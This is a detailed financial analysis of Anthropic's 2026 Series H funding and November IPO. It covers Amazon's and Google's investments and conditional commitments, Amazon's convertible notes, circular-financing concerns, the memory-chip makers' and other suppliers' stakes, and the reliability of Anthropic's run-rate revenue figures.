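The public has more reason for concern, because it can't sell its exposure to a dangerous AI model. It relies on the trust, which depends heavily on who the trustees are. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, who called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped pick the first trustees. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body, and only one of its four current members, Fontaine, works mainly on security policy. Frazier also found no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board, rather than management, to decide whether to release a powerful but risky model.

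The trust was slow to use the power it did have. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, the month of the Series H. By early October the trust hadn't replaced him, so it had chosen only three of the six directors, and the chief executive has the deciding vote in a tie.

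## The $15 billion from Amazon and other cloud providers

Amazon's filings describe in detail the $5 billion it put into the Series H. The other $10 billion of the hyperscalers' $15 billion very probably came from Google, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the quarterly report of Google's parent, Alphabet, confirms this.

### Amazon's $5 billion

On 20 April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. That first $5 billion was separate from the $5 billion Amazon put into the Series H. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) lists two purchases from Amazon's second-quarter report, $5 billion of Series G stock and $5 billion of Series H stock. The two are easy to confuse because the April $5 billion and Google's $10 billion from the same month also add up to $15 billion.

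In its first-quarter report, Amazon (2026) disclosed an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and said that any amount it invested this way would be deducted from the $20 billion. Amazon used the whole option in the Series H, which left $15 billion, according to its second-quarter report as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

Amazon's $5 billion was part of the $20 billion it had promised in April, but it arrived sooner than it would have under the April terms, which let Anthropic draw on the money only after Amazon had delivered new computing capacity. Anthropic called the hyperscalers' money "previously committed". That is accurate for the $20 billion as a whole, though Amazon did not have to invest in this round.

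Amazon paid very different prices for the two purchases. Bloomberg reported a $350 billion valuation for the April investment, which fits with Amazon receiving Series G stock. That would also explain why Forge lists no Series H stock at February's price, even though Bloomberg was probably right about what Amazon paid in April. Amazon almost certainly paid the full price in the Series H, since Forge lists it among the main investors in a class that sold at $589.01 a share. At Forge's prices, $5 billion bought about 19.3 million shares in April and about 8.5 million in May. By the end of May, the April shares were worth $11.4 billion.

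### The other $10 billion

Few companies count as hyperscalers. Microsoft had promised up to $5 billion in November 2025, some of which may already have gone into the Series G. Even if Microsoft put the full amount into the Series H, someone else must have supplied at least $5 billion, and Google is the obvious candidate. Nvidia had promised up to $10 billion, but it seems less likely because it is mainly a chip designer and bought $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, linked that purchase to Nvidia's earlier promise.

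Google's agreement, which became public in April, resembled Amazon's. Google would invest $10 billion at once and up to $30 billion later. Alphabet (2026) reported that at the end of June it had committed $20 billion of future funding to an unnamed company, payable in instalments if that company meets operational and financial targets up to 2030. It had no such commitment at the end of 2025. If the company is Anthropic, Google had invested $10 billion of the later $30 billion by 30 June, most likely in the Series H.

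Alphabet's spending points the same way. The total cost of its private shareholdings rose from $28.4 billion to $47.6 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase of $19.2 billion is close to two purchases of $10 billion, one in April and one in May. (The rocket company SpaceX left this category when it listed in June, so Alphabet's new purchases probably came to slightly more than the increase.)

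There is some evidence against a second purchase. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Google had invested $13.3 billion in total and had promised up to $30 billion more, and these figures do not include another $10 billion. But they also match Google's position just after the April agreement, so Fortune may not have updated them. In early September, AllMind, which relied only on public documents, still could not identify the $10 billion.

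### How much of the company it bought

If Google made a second purchase at the Series H price, the simple sum from May still works, and $65 billion bought 6.7% of the company. But Anthropic may instead have counted Google's April investment, made at February's price, as part of the round. In that case Google's $10 billion bought as many shares as

$10 billion × ($589.01 ÷ $259.14) ≈ $22.7 billion

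would have bought in May. The round's investors would then own

($50 billion + $5 billion + $22.7 billion) ÷ $965 billion ≈ 8.1%

of Anthropic.

Figures from the November listing are roughly consistent with Google having bought about $10 billion of shares at the Series H price. Google owned about 1.65 billion shares before it bought any in the offering. Anthropic had split its stock by then. The ratio was probably ten for one, since Amazon's old notes convert at about $3.37 a share, a tenth of the average price of the two lower-priced Series H classes on Forge's page. The Series H price of $589.01 would then equal about $58.90 per new share, making Google's shares worth about $97 billion. Alphabet revalued only $87.9 billion of its private holdings in the second quarter. Shares Google had just bought at the Series H price would not have needed a new value, which would explain the gap of close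 to $10 billion.

That favours the 6.7% figure, but not conclusively. Google may have acquired some of its shares after June, and Alphabet may have valued non-voting stock slightly lower.

### The money that depends on conditions

In addition to the $15 billion, Amazon and Google had offered to invest more than twice that amount later, subject to conditions that differ considerably between the two companies.

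Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic can then choose whether to take it. Anthropic would now give Amazon common stock in return, whereas before the listing it would have given new convertible notes. The offer expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. The arrangement works much like credit from a supplier, because the cash becomes available at about the time Anthropic starts to owe money for the new capacity.

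Rijo found in the contracts that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. The arrangement protects Google better than it protects Anthropic, because if sales stall, Anthropic could miss the targets and lose access to the money just when it needs it.

Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock at the IPO price, and any purchase would reduce the rest of its promised funding by the same amount. It used the full option in November. The table shows how much of each company's promised funding remains. The two Google entries marked "probably" are based on the interpretation of Alphabet's report above.

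| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Invested in April 2026 | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Promised for later | up to $20 billion | up to $30 billion |
| Main condition | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Anthropic meets revenue targets |
| Used in the Series H | $5 billion | probably $10 billion |
| Used at the listing | none | $10 billion |
| Left over | up to $15 billion | probably up to $10 billion |

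Google probably can't buy its later shares at the old $350 billion valuation. A right to invest $20 billion at that valuation would have been worth about $25 billion by the end of June, but Alphabet valued its $20 billion commitment as a $457 million liability. Assuming again that Anthropic is the unnamed company, the price of future instalments most likely moves with Anthropic's share price.

Amazon's contract caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the final prospectus that Amazon owned 14.6% after the listing. The two percentages must use different share counts. Amazon had 1.94 billion of the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, which would be 12% of a total of about 16.1 billion, so the contract probably also counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue.

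The cap limits how many of Amazon's notes can turn into shares at any one time, which still keeps Amazon's ownership well below the 23.6% it would otherwise have. Fortune (2026) reported in June that estimates put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens, worth about $135 billion to $160 billion at May's valuation. Those estimates were slightly low, because Amazon's shares and remaining notes together come to about 19% of the fully diluted share count at the listing.

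### Amazon's convertible notes

Assuming a ten-for-one split, about 92% of the shares that Amazon owns or can claim came from $8 billion it lent through convertible notes before 2026. The $10 billion it invested in April and May bought the other 8%.

Amazon bought those notes between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. It turned some of them into preferred stock without votes in early 2025 and early 2026. Notes with a face value of about $6.2 billion were left when Anthropic listed, and they convert into a fixed number of shares:

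$6.2 billion ÷ 1.84 billion shares ≈ $3.37 a share

Amazon pays nothing more when the notes convert. They convert into a fixed number of shares, so each $1 increase in the share price adds $1.84 billion to their value. The table shows the effect, with the Series G and Series H prices adjusted for the likely split.

| Share price | Value of 1.84 billion shares |
|---|---|
| $3.37 (conversion price) | $6.2 billion |
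| $25.91 (Series G, February 2026) | $47.7 billion |
| $58.90 (Series H, May 2026) | $108.4 billion |
| $83.00 (listing, November 2026) | $152.8 billion |

Until the notes convert, Anthropic records them as debt at their current value rather than their $6.2 billion face value. It therefore records a non-cash loss each time its share price rises.

This is why Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, attributed $72.4 billion of it to the rising value of convertible notes. According to EconoTimes, the charge also covers derivatives and SAFEs, agreements in which an investor pays now and receives shares later. Amazon's notes alone can explain most of the charge, since moving from the Series G price to the Series H price adds about $61 billion to their value in the table. Anthropic's operating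 loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

The charge does reflect a real cost to the other shareholders. Amazon's $6.2 billion now gives it a claim on stock worth nearly 25 times as much, which leaves them with a smaller share of the company. But they took on that cost when Anthropic issued the notes. In 2023 Anthropic was a much riskier company, and nobody would have paid close to the 2026 price for its stock. The notes look like a terrible deal for Anthropic mainly because its business has done so well since.

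Anthropic will probably report more charges on the notes, because most of them have not yet converted into shares. Under the 12% cap, the notes could convert into only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares at the listing. The remaining 84% are still notes, and some can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Mowshowitz's view that the notes have in effect become shares is therefore mostly wrong for the accounts, though it is reasonable as economics, since Amazon would hardly give up $152.8 billion of stock to get $6.2 billion back. Until the notes convert, each $10 rise or fall in the share price raises or lowers Anthropic's reported loss by about $15.5 billion. Its last valuation of the notes before the listing was $22.3 billion below their value at $83 a share, so its fourth-quarter accounts will probably show another large charge unless the stock falls.

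The estimate that Series H investors own about 16% of Anthropic is probably too high. It assumed that the two low-priced classes of stock on Forge's page were notes that converted in May. But the average price of those classes matches the price in Amazon's notes, which Amazon still held in November. Anthropic had therefore probably set those shares aside without issuing them. If so, investors who put in money during the round got between 6% and 8% of the company.

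### Amazon's profit from the same price rise

Amazon gained from the rise in Anthropic's share price, but its reported profit doesn't match Anthropic's loss because the two come mostly from different securities. Anthropic's loss comes mainly from the notes, and Amazon leaves gains on its notes out of net income until they convert. Amazon's profit comes mostly from the preferred stock it already holds, which it revalues when a funding round sets a new price.

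Amazon said in its second-quarter report, as quoted by AllMind, that it had "recorded upward adjustments of approximately $50.5 billion in Q2 2026" to its Anthropic preferred stock. The first quarter had already brought $16.8 billion, with $12.3 billion from the Series G price and $4.5 billion from converted notes.

These gains make Amazon's profits hard to compare from one quarter to the next. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter, up from $18.2 billion a year earlier. This included $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. Net income fell to $20.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), even though operating profit rose at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division.

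Alphabet had an even larger gain, $77.4 billion on its private holdings in the second quarter. It didn't name the companies, but Fortune attributed the gain to Anthropic. Neither Amazon nor Alphabet can spend such gains unless it sells shares. In the twelve months to September, Amazon's free cash flow (the cash left after it pays for buildings and equipment) was minus $42.4 billion, mainly because it spent so much on AI infrastructure.

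### Does the money go in a circle?

Critics call deals like these circular financing. A cloud company invests in an AI company, which spends the money on the cloud company's services. The cloud company can then report higher sales, although no new customer has paid for anything. If investors mistake those sales for outside demand, they may pay too much for both companies.

Anthropic could spend Amazon's $5 billion on AWS, where it has promised to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, or $11 billion a year on average. At that rate, the $5 billion would pay for about five and a half months of computing. AWS would record $5 billion of revenue and, at its third-quarter profit margin of 39%, about $1.9 billion of operating profit. Amazon would get its $5 billion back, spend about $3.1 billion supplying the computing, and still own $5 billion of Anthropic stock.

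Amazon also has an incentive to support a high price, which would raise the value of the stock it already owns. But Amazon supplied less than a tenth of the Series H, and four investment firms had agreed on the price with Anthropic two weeks before the announcement. Amazon's $5 billion is therefore unlikely to have produced its $50.5 billion gain.

The circle is also incomplete, because Amazon has not promised nearly enough to cover Anthropic's bills:

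| Amazon's money | Amount | Share of the $110 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Series H investment | $5 billion | 4.5% |
| Everything invested since 2023 | $18 billion | 16% |
| Including the $15 billion still on offer | $33 billion | 30% |

Even if Anthropic spent every dollar from Amazon on AWS, it would still have to find $77 billion elsewhere. AWS is only one of its suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's total compute commitments at $895.4 billion.

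Anthropic's spending, at an average of $2.75 billion a quarter, would be about 6% of AWS's third-quarter revenue but about a fifth of that revenue's increase from a year earlier. Amazon has a similar arrangement with OpenAI, in which it agreed to invest $50 billion and OpenAI agreed to spend $138 billion on AWS. An estimate of how much AWS's growth depends on companies that Amazon finances should include both.

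The main reply to the objection is that outside customers pay for Claude. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Its operating cash flow was positive in the first half, which is stronger evidence than the revenue because it means customers' payments more than covered the running costs Anthropic paid in cash, including computing.

Anthropic had also spent very little of its investors' money. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so a net of at most about $10 billion of that money could have gone back to suppliers, whatever the contracts allowed. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) said Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without generating any cumulative free cash flow. That makes the business sound far more wasteful than it was, since most of the capital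 was still unspent.

In the first half, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These sales are not necessarily circular, because a marketplace passes on payments from other businesses. Nolan reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Those five are almost certainly businesses that use Claude, because the share would have been much higher if Anthropic had counted the three cloud companies as the customers for everything they resell. Even if all five were suppliers buying for themselves, about three quarters of the revenue would come from other customers.

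Some AI start-ups pay for Claude with money from their investors, a less obvious kind of circularity that is harder to rule out. Those payments could stop if investors lost interest in AI. Knowing what share of revenue comes from such customers, and how much Amazon, Google and Microsoft spend on Claude for their own use, would help separate real demand from recycled investment.

On the evidence so far, outside demand explains Anthropic's sales much better than circular financing does. The coming years are less certain, because the computing bills will grow and suppliers are offering more ways to postpone them. Rijo found, for instance, that Broadcom lets Anthropic cover chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, which could make its cash flow look healthier than its business is. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of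 $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. The critics will have a much better case if Anthropic has to pay its AWS bills with supplier credit and Amazon's remaining $15 billion rather than with customers' payments.

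## Memory-chip makers as shareholders

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make memory chips, which Claude needs to run. Unlike Amazon and Google, they don't rent computing capacity to Anthropic or resell Claude. Anthropic's May announcement called them "strategic infrastructure partners" and listed them separately from the investment firms.

### What high-bandwidth memory does

An AI processor can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows that gap. Manufacturers stack thin layers of DRAM, a computer's normal working memory, and join them with vertical wires. The stacks sit next to the processor in the same package, so data can travel over thousands of short connections at once.

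Suppose a model consists of 100 billion numbers of one byte each, or 100 gigabytes. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read all of them. With HBM that delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, this takes

100 ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125 seconds

so the processor can write at most 80 tokens a second for one user. With ordinary server memory at 500 gigabytes a second, it could write only five. In practice a processor uses each reading for many users at once, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. The amount of HBM therefore limits how many customers one chip can serve.

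SK hynix had 56.4% of the HBM market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *SK hynix (000660) Registration filing summary* (2026). Samsung and Micron make nearly all the rest. A new DRAM factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and repeated price collapses have driven weaker producers out of the business. HBM is even harder to make, because one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. Processor companies also test a supplier's stacks for months before approving them, so a newcomer can't win orders just by offering a lower price.

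This made it hard to increase supply when demand jumped. SK hynix shipped about as much DRAM in the first quarter of 2026 as in the quarter before, and 9% more in the second, according to SK Securities' *SK 하이닉스 2Q26 Conference call* (2026). Its average price rose by 64% and then by another 29%:

1.64 × 1.29 ≈ 2.12

The price more than doubled in six months, though part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive products. SK hynix's operating profit was 76% of its second-quarter revenue. Samsung's memory sales rose from 21.2 trillion won to 120.8 trillion won in a year.

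Buyers of ordinary memory suffered too, because HBM needs more silicon per gigabyte and takes factory space from other products. *삼성전자, 상반기 R&D·시설투자 55조 '역대 최대'…폰 메모리값은 3배로* (박, 2026) reports that memory for Samsung's phones cost 211% more in the first half of 2026 than on average in 2025. Samsung's phone and appliance division lost money in the second quarter, partly because of component costs (Fortune, 2026). The company expected server memory to remain scarce for the rest of the year.

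Large customers responded by booking supply years ahead. By late July SK hynix had long-term contracts with more than ten companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Money Today's *Secured five years of demand* (2026).

### How much they invested

Neither Anthropic nor the three memory makers gave a figure when they announced the Series H investments.

| Company | Sum invested in the Series H | Supply agreement |
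|---|---|---|
| Samsung | not disclosed; "several trillion won" in the Korean press | expected by the Korean press |
| SK hynix | not disclosed | expected by the Korean press |
| Micron | not disclosed | announced 22 June, without volumes or prices |

The figure for Samsung comes from unnamed industry sources, whom Kim (2026) quoted in *Samsung Electronics and SK hynix to Invest Trillions of Won in Anthropic* three days after the announcement. The sources also said that Samsung had invested the most of the three chip makers.

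Samsung Electronics' *반기연결재무제표에 대한 검토보고서* (2026) allows a rough check. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 2.05 trillion won on shareholdings in a category it uses mainly for strategic stakes, up from 0.05 trillion won in the same period of 2025. Almost all the new money went into assets without a market price, which is consistent with buying shares in a private company.

The 2.05 trillion won is about $1.3 billion at the late-June rate of 1,533 won to the dollar given in SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026). If Samsung paid for its Anthropic shares by the end of June and recorded them in this category, they cost at most that much, and "several trillion won" was probably an exaggeration.

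If Samsung was also the largest investor of the three memory makers, together they invested at most about $4 billion, or 8% of the $50 billion that didn't come from hyperscalers. The lead firms' reported minimum leaves up to $42 billion unexplained, and the memory makers therefore can't account for much of it.

Micron described its deal in more detail than the Korean companies did but did not disclose how much money was involved. Micron (2026) announced on 22 June that it had invested in the Series H and signed an agreement to supply Anthropic with memory and storage. The companies would also jointly study how memory performs when Claude runs, and Micron would keep using Claude for programming, engineering and manufacturing. The Next Web's *Micron and Anthropic sign a multi-year AI memory supply deal* said that any estimate of the deal's size would be guesswork.

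### Did the shares buy priority in supply?

Anthropic said only that its relationships with the three companies would help it expand computing capacity reliably and at the pace its customers need. It didn't mention guaranteed volumes or priority over other buyers. Any link between the investments and priority is an inference, though a natural one in a shortage.

Micron's deal is the best evidence of a link between the chip makers' investments and Anthropic's memory supply, because the investment and the supply agreement came at the same time. Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of computing, said the partnership would help "secure the supply we need". But a supply contract can do that even if the supplier owns no shares.

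A customer that wants priority usually pays its suppliers in advance or promises to buy a minimum amount, but here the suppliers paid the customer. Kim compares Samsung's investment with its 2012 purchase of roughly 700 billion won of shares in ASML, which makes machines for printing chips. Samsung eventually earned about eight times its money. That may be an encouraging precedent for the return on this investment, but it has little bearing on supply, because Samsung was ASML's customer.

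Investors wanted more Series H shares than they could get, so the chance to buy some was a favour Anthropic could offer suppliers in exchange for memory. After adjusting for the likely stock split, $1 billion of Series H shares was worth about $1.4 billion at the listing price in November. But that $0.4 billion gain is only about 1% of the roughly $40 billion operating profit SK hynix made in the second quarter alone, too little to make a memory maker turn away a customer that pays better.

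Priority would also have been of limited use to Anthropic in May, because it mostly rents its computing. Other companies buy the HBM for the Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips that run Claude. A direct promise of HBM becomes much more valuable if Anthropic orders chips of its own, and it was soon planning to:

- In early July Edaily's *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 파운드리와 AI 칩 생산 검토* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering having Samsung make an AI chip for it with its advanced 2-nanometre process.
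- On 25 July SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said on stage with Dario Amodei that Anthropic had asked SK hynix for supplies to make its own chips, according to King (2026), in *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*.
- By 6 August Anthropic had made its chip plans official, and Samsung was still hoping for the order, according to 조 (2026), in *앤스로픽도 AI칩 직접 만든다…삼성전자 2나노 수주 '촉각'*.

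Korean newspapers had suspected since May that Samsung would make chips for Anthropic. Anthropic had written that the three companies' technology was critical to the world's supply of memory, storage and logic chips. Logic chips do the calculating, and Samsung runs a large business making them for other companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Foundry Likely to Win Anthropic "Claude AI Chip" Orders* took the mention of logic chips as a sign of future orders. That was weak evidence, but the events of July made the guess look much more plausible. The investments make more sense as preparation for Anthropic's own chips than as a way to get through the 2026 shortage.

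### Seven suppliers at the listing

Micron was the only one of the three memory makers to buy more shares when Anthropic went public in November. It was among seven suppliers that agreed to buy $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the offering price of $83 a share. The sale was a private placement, in which Anthropic sold the shares directly to chosen buyers instead of to the public. The amounts and share counts below come from the final prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors reported them.

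| Buyer | What it supplies | Amount | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | cloud computing and AI chips | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million |
| Nvidia | AI processors | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million |
| AMD | AI processors | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million |
| Broadcom | leased computing equipment | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million |
| Micron | memory and storage | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million |
| Microsoft | cloud computing | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million |
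| TSMC's investment arm | chip manufacturing | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million |

Together they bought about 2.4% of the company. Google's purchase used an option it already held. Each supplier had committed a sum in dollars before knowing the price and accepted whatever price the offering produced, so their purchases are poor evidence that $83 was a good price. At $74, the middle of the original price range, the same money would have bought 38 million more shares.

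The arrangement saved Anthropic roughly $176 million in fees, because it paid the banks about 56 cents for each share they sold to the public but nothing for the suppliers' shares. The placement could go ahead only if the IPO did, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026), but the IPO could proceed without the placement. The suppliers did not have to sign a lock-up, a promise to keep their shares for a set time, but US rules still restrict the resale of privately placed stock, usually for at least six months.

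AMD's purchase has the clearest link to an order. In July AMD signed a hardware supply agreement with Anthropic under which it would also invest up to $5 billion, and its $2.5 billion purchase counted towards that sum. Nvidia similarly promised in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion as part of a larger deal. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026), Anthropic agreed in that deal to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia chips. In both cases the seller invested in a customer that was committing to its products. AMD has a good reason to do this because it is trying to win business from Nvidia. A memory maker that can already sell everything it produces has much less need to invest in its customers.

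Some suppliers' shares are small compared with what Anthropic owes them. Broadcom's $1 billion is less than 1% of the roughly $125.2 billion in rent it is due over five years. Broadcom is also a possible lender to Anthropic, as Zinner noted in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). If Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could lose rent, loans and the value of its shares at the same time. Microsoft is due at least $47.2 billion by June 2033, also far more than it invested in November.

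### Why a memory maker's motives differ from a cloud provider's

A cloud provider can earn money from Anthropic by renting it computing capacity and by keeping part of the price when its own customers buy Claude through its marketplace. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, so each has a reason to keep it popular and to host as much of Anthropic's computing as possible. If Anthropic moved its work from Amazon to Google, Amazon would lose a very large customer.

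Memory makers depend much less on which AI company does well. They sell HBM for Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, which can run almost any company's models. If OpenAI took half of Anthropic's customers, SK hynix would probably sell about as much memory as before, so it has little reason to pay for Anthropic's success in particular. Herald Business' *Circular-trading concerns raised as Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix also join Series H* raised a common worry about circular financing, but Samsung's investment was at most about 2% of its memory sales in a single quarter.

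The bigger danger for memory makers is the end of the shortage. They have often built too many factories in good years, and prices then collapsed. A customer's promise to keep buying is most valuable when that happens. Money Today's *SK Hynix "Long-term contracts with over 10 companies including NVIDIA"* (2026) reports that SK hynix's recent contracts put customers under a stronger obligation to buy. Anthropic shares offer no such protection. A fall in AI spending would probably reduce both memory sales and the value of the shares, so owning them adds to a risk the companies already have.

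Baillie Gifford, Coatue and Situational Awareness have chosen to take that risk on both sides. All three invested in the Series H and expressed interest in buying up to $7 billion of SK hynix shares at its US listing in July.

By working closely with Anthropic, Micron can also learn how a leading AI model uses memory and design its next products accordingly. Samsung could win Anthropic as a customer for manufacturing as well as memory, which probably gave it the strongest business reason of the three memory makers to invest.

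The cloud providers may be less pleased if these relationships succeed, because while HBM is scarce, every stack that goes into a chip of Anthropic's own is one that Google or Amazon can't put into the chips they rent out.

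## The $47 billion revenue run rate and the comparison with OpenAI's revenue

The only sales figure in Anthropic's May announcement was a run-rate revenue that had passed $47 billion earlier that month. The accounts Anthropic published in the autumn support that figure to within several per cent, and make it likely that the company had overtaken OpenAI in revenue by May. The comparison with OpenAI is less certain because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently and OpenAI's revenue figures come from press reports rather than published accounts.

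### How Anthropic calculates the figure

Anthropic mainly charges customers either for the amount of text that Claude reads and writes or through a fixed monthly subscription. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), the prospectus annualises revenue by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, multiplying monthly subscription fees by 12, and adding the results.

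Usage fees made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported. If the mix was the same in May, the $47 billion would have looked roughly like this:

($2.89 billion of usage × 13) + ($0.78 billion of subscriptions × 12) ≈ $47 billion

A 28-day window always contains four full weeks, so the number of weekends in a month can't distort the run rate. But annualizing the window's revenue magnifies anything unusual. An extra $100 million of usage in one window adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if customers never repeat it.

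Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the run rate when it announced the Series H. The software developer Willison (2026) at first assumed that it had multiplied the latest month's revenue by 12, which is the usual approach. Two days later, Willison quoted Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, whose unnamed source had described the formula that later appeared in the prospectus. Anthropic therefore probably didn't change its method between May and the autumn, so its figures from that period should be comparable.

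The prospectus warns that the run rate is neither official revenue nor a forecast, and that holidays can affect it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) adds that the figure relies on internal data that no outsider has verified.

Anthropic had revenue of about $8.9 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, so the May run rate of $47 billion was more than five times as high. Both numbers can be right, because the run rate is a few weeks of revenue scaled up to a full year.

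### From $87 million to $81 billion

Most of the figures in the table come from Anthropic. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) collected several of the older ones. The July figure comes from a Reuters report, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO* summarised.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Source |
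|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | Patience |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | Patience |
| August 2025 | more than $5 billion | Anthropic |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | Patience |
| 6 April 2026 | more than $30 billion | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | more than $47 billion | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | about $65 billion | Reuters |
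| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | calculation by Ehsan |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | prospectus |

The run rate grew fastest just before the Series H. It more than doubled between mid-February and early April, then grew by more than another 50% by the announcement at the end of May. The growth seems to have surprised even Anthropic. Its longer-term projections for investors, which Patience attributes to reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Information, had revenue reaching $70 billion in 2028. The run rate passed that level in September 2026.

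Patience estimates that businesses supplied about 80% of the revenue. By early April, more than 1,000 of them were spending at a rate above $1 million a year, twice as many as in February. In the twelve months to the end of September, more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of customers above $100,000 rose from 950 to 11,900 in a year.

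Existing customers also spent much more. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. At 900%, customers who had paid $1 million would now be paying $9 million. Anthropic's total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same year, so if the measure covers all customers, roughly three quarters of its sales came from customers it already had a year earlier.

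Claude Code helps explain how a customer's bill can grow ninefold. A chatbot answers a question in a few hundred words, while a programming agent can spend hours reading files, writing code, running tests and trying again, and the customer pays for all of it. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its launch. By February it accounted for at least $2.5 billion of the $14 billion run rate, or about 18%. Programming's total share is probably higher, because other companies also build coding tools on Claude and pay for it as ordinary usage.

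Growth slowed in the summer, with the run rate rising only about 9% from July to the end of September, less than it had in some single months. Anthropic says in its prospectus that cloud providers had at times supplied less computing capacity than it wanted, which limits how much usage it can sell. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue compared with the second quarter. If customers had used Claude just as much without these reductions, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

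Mowshowitz puts more weight on the competition. He thinks several of Anthropic's Opus models disappointed users while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them, and that rules on keeping customers' data made Anthropic's Fable model harder to sell. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The run rate rose by about 14% in October alone, which is early support for that forecast, but one month can't show which of his explanations was right.

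### Checking the May figure against the accounts

A run rate of $47 billion a year is $3.92 billion a month. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives second-quarter revenue as $11.555 billion, which is $3.85 billion a month. The two monthly figures differ by less than 2%.

The same check works for other quarters. In the table, fourth-quarter revenue is the 2025 total minus revenue for the first nine months, and the first-quarter loss is the half-year result minus the second-quarter result.

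| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run rates given for the quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $8.2 billion | $9 billion (end) | loss |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion | $14 billion (February), $19 billion (March) | loss of about $1.67 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion | $30 billion (April), $47 billion (May) | profit of $974 million |
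| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion (July), $71 billion (end) | loss of $567 million |

Anthropic's revenue did not come in far below its run rates in any of these four quarters. It would have if the company had invented or badly inflated those rates.

A stricter test of the May figure shows a small gap between the quarter's revenue and the reported run rates. If the run rate crossed $47 billion in mid-May, Anthropic would have taken in about $3.6 billion over the previous 28 days. If sales in the first half of April ran at $35 billion a year, they added another $1.5 billion. That leaves $6.4 billion for the last 47 days of the quarter, a pace of about $50 billion a year. But Reuters put the run rate at about $65 billion by July, so the average pace from mid-May to the end of June should have been closer to $55 billion or $60 billion.

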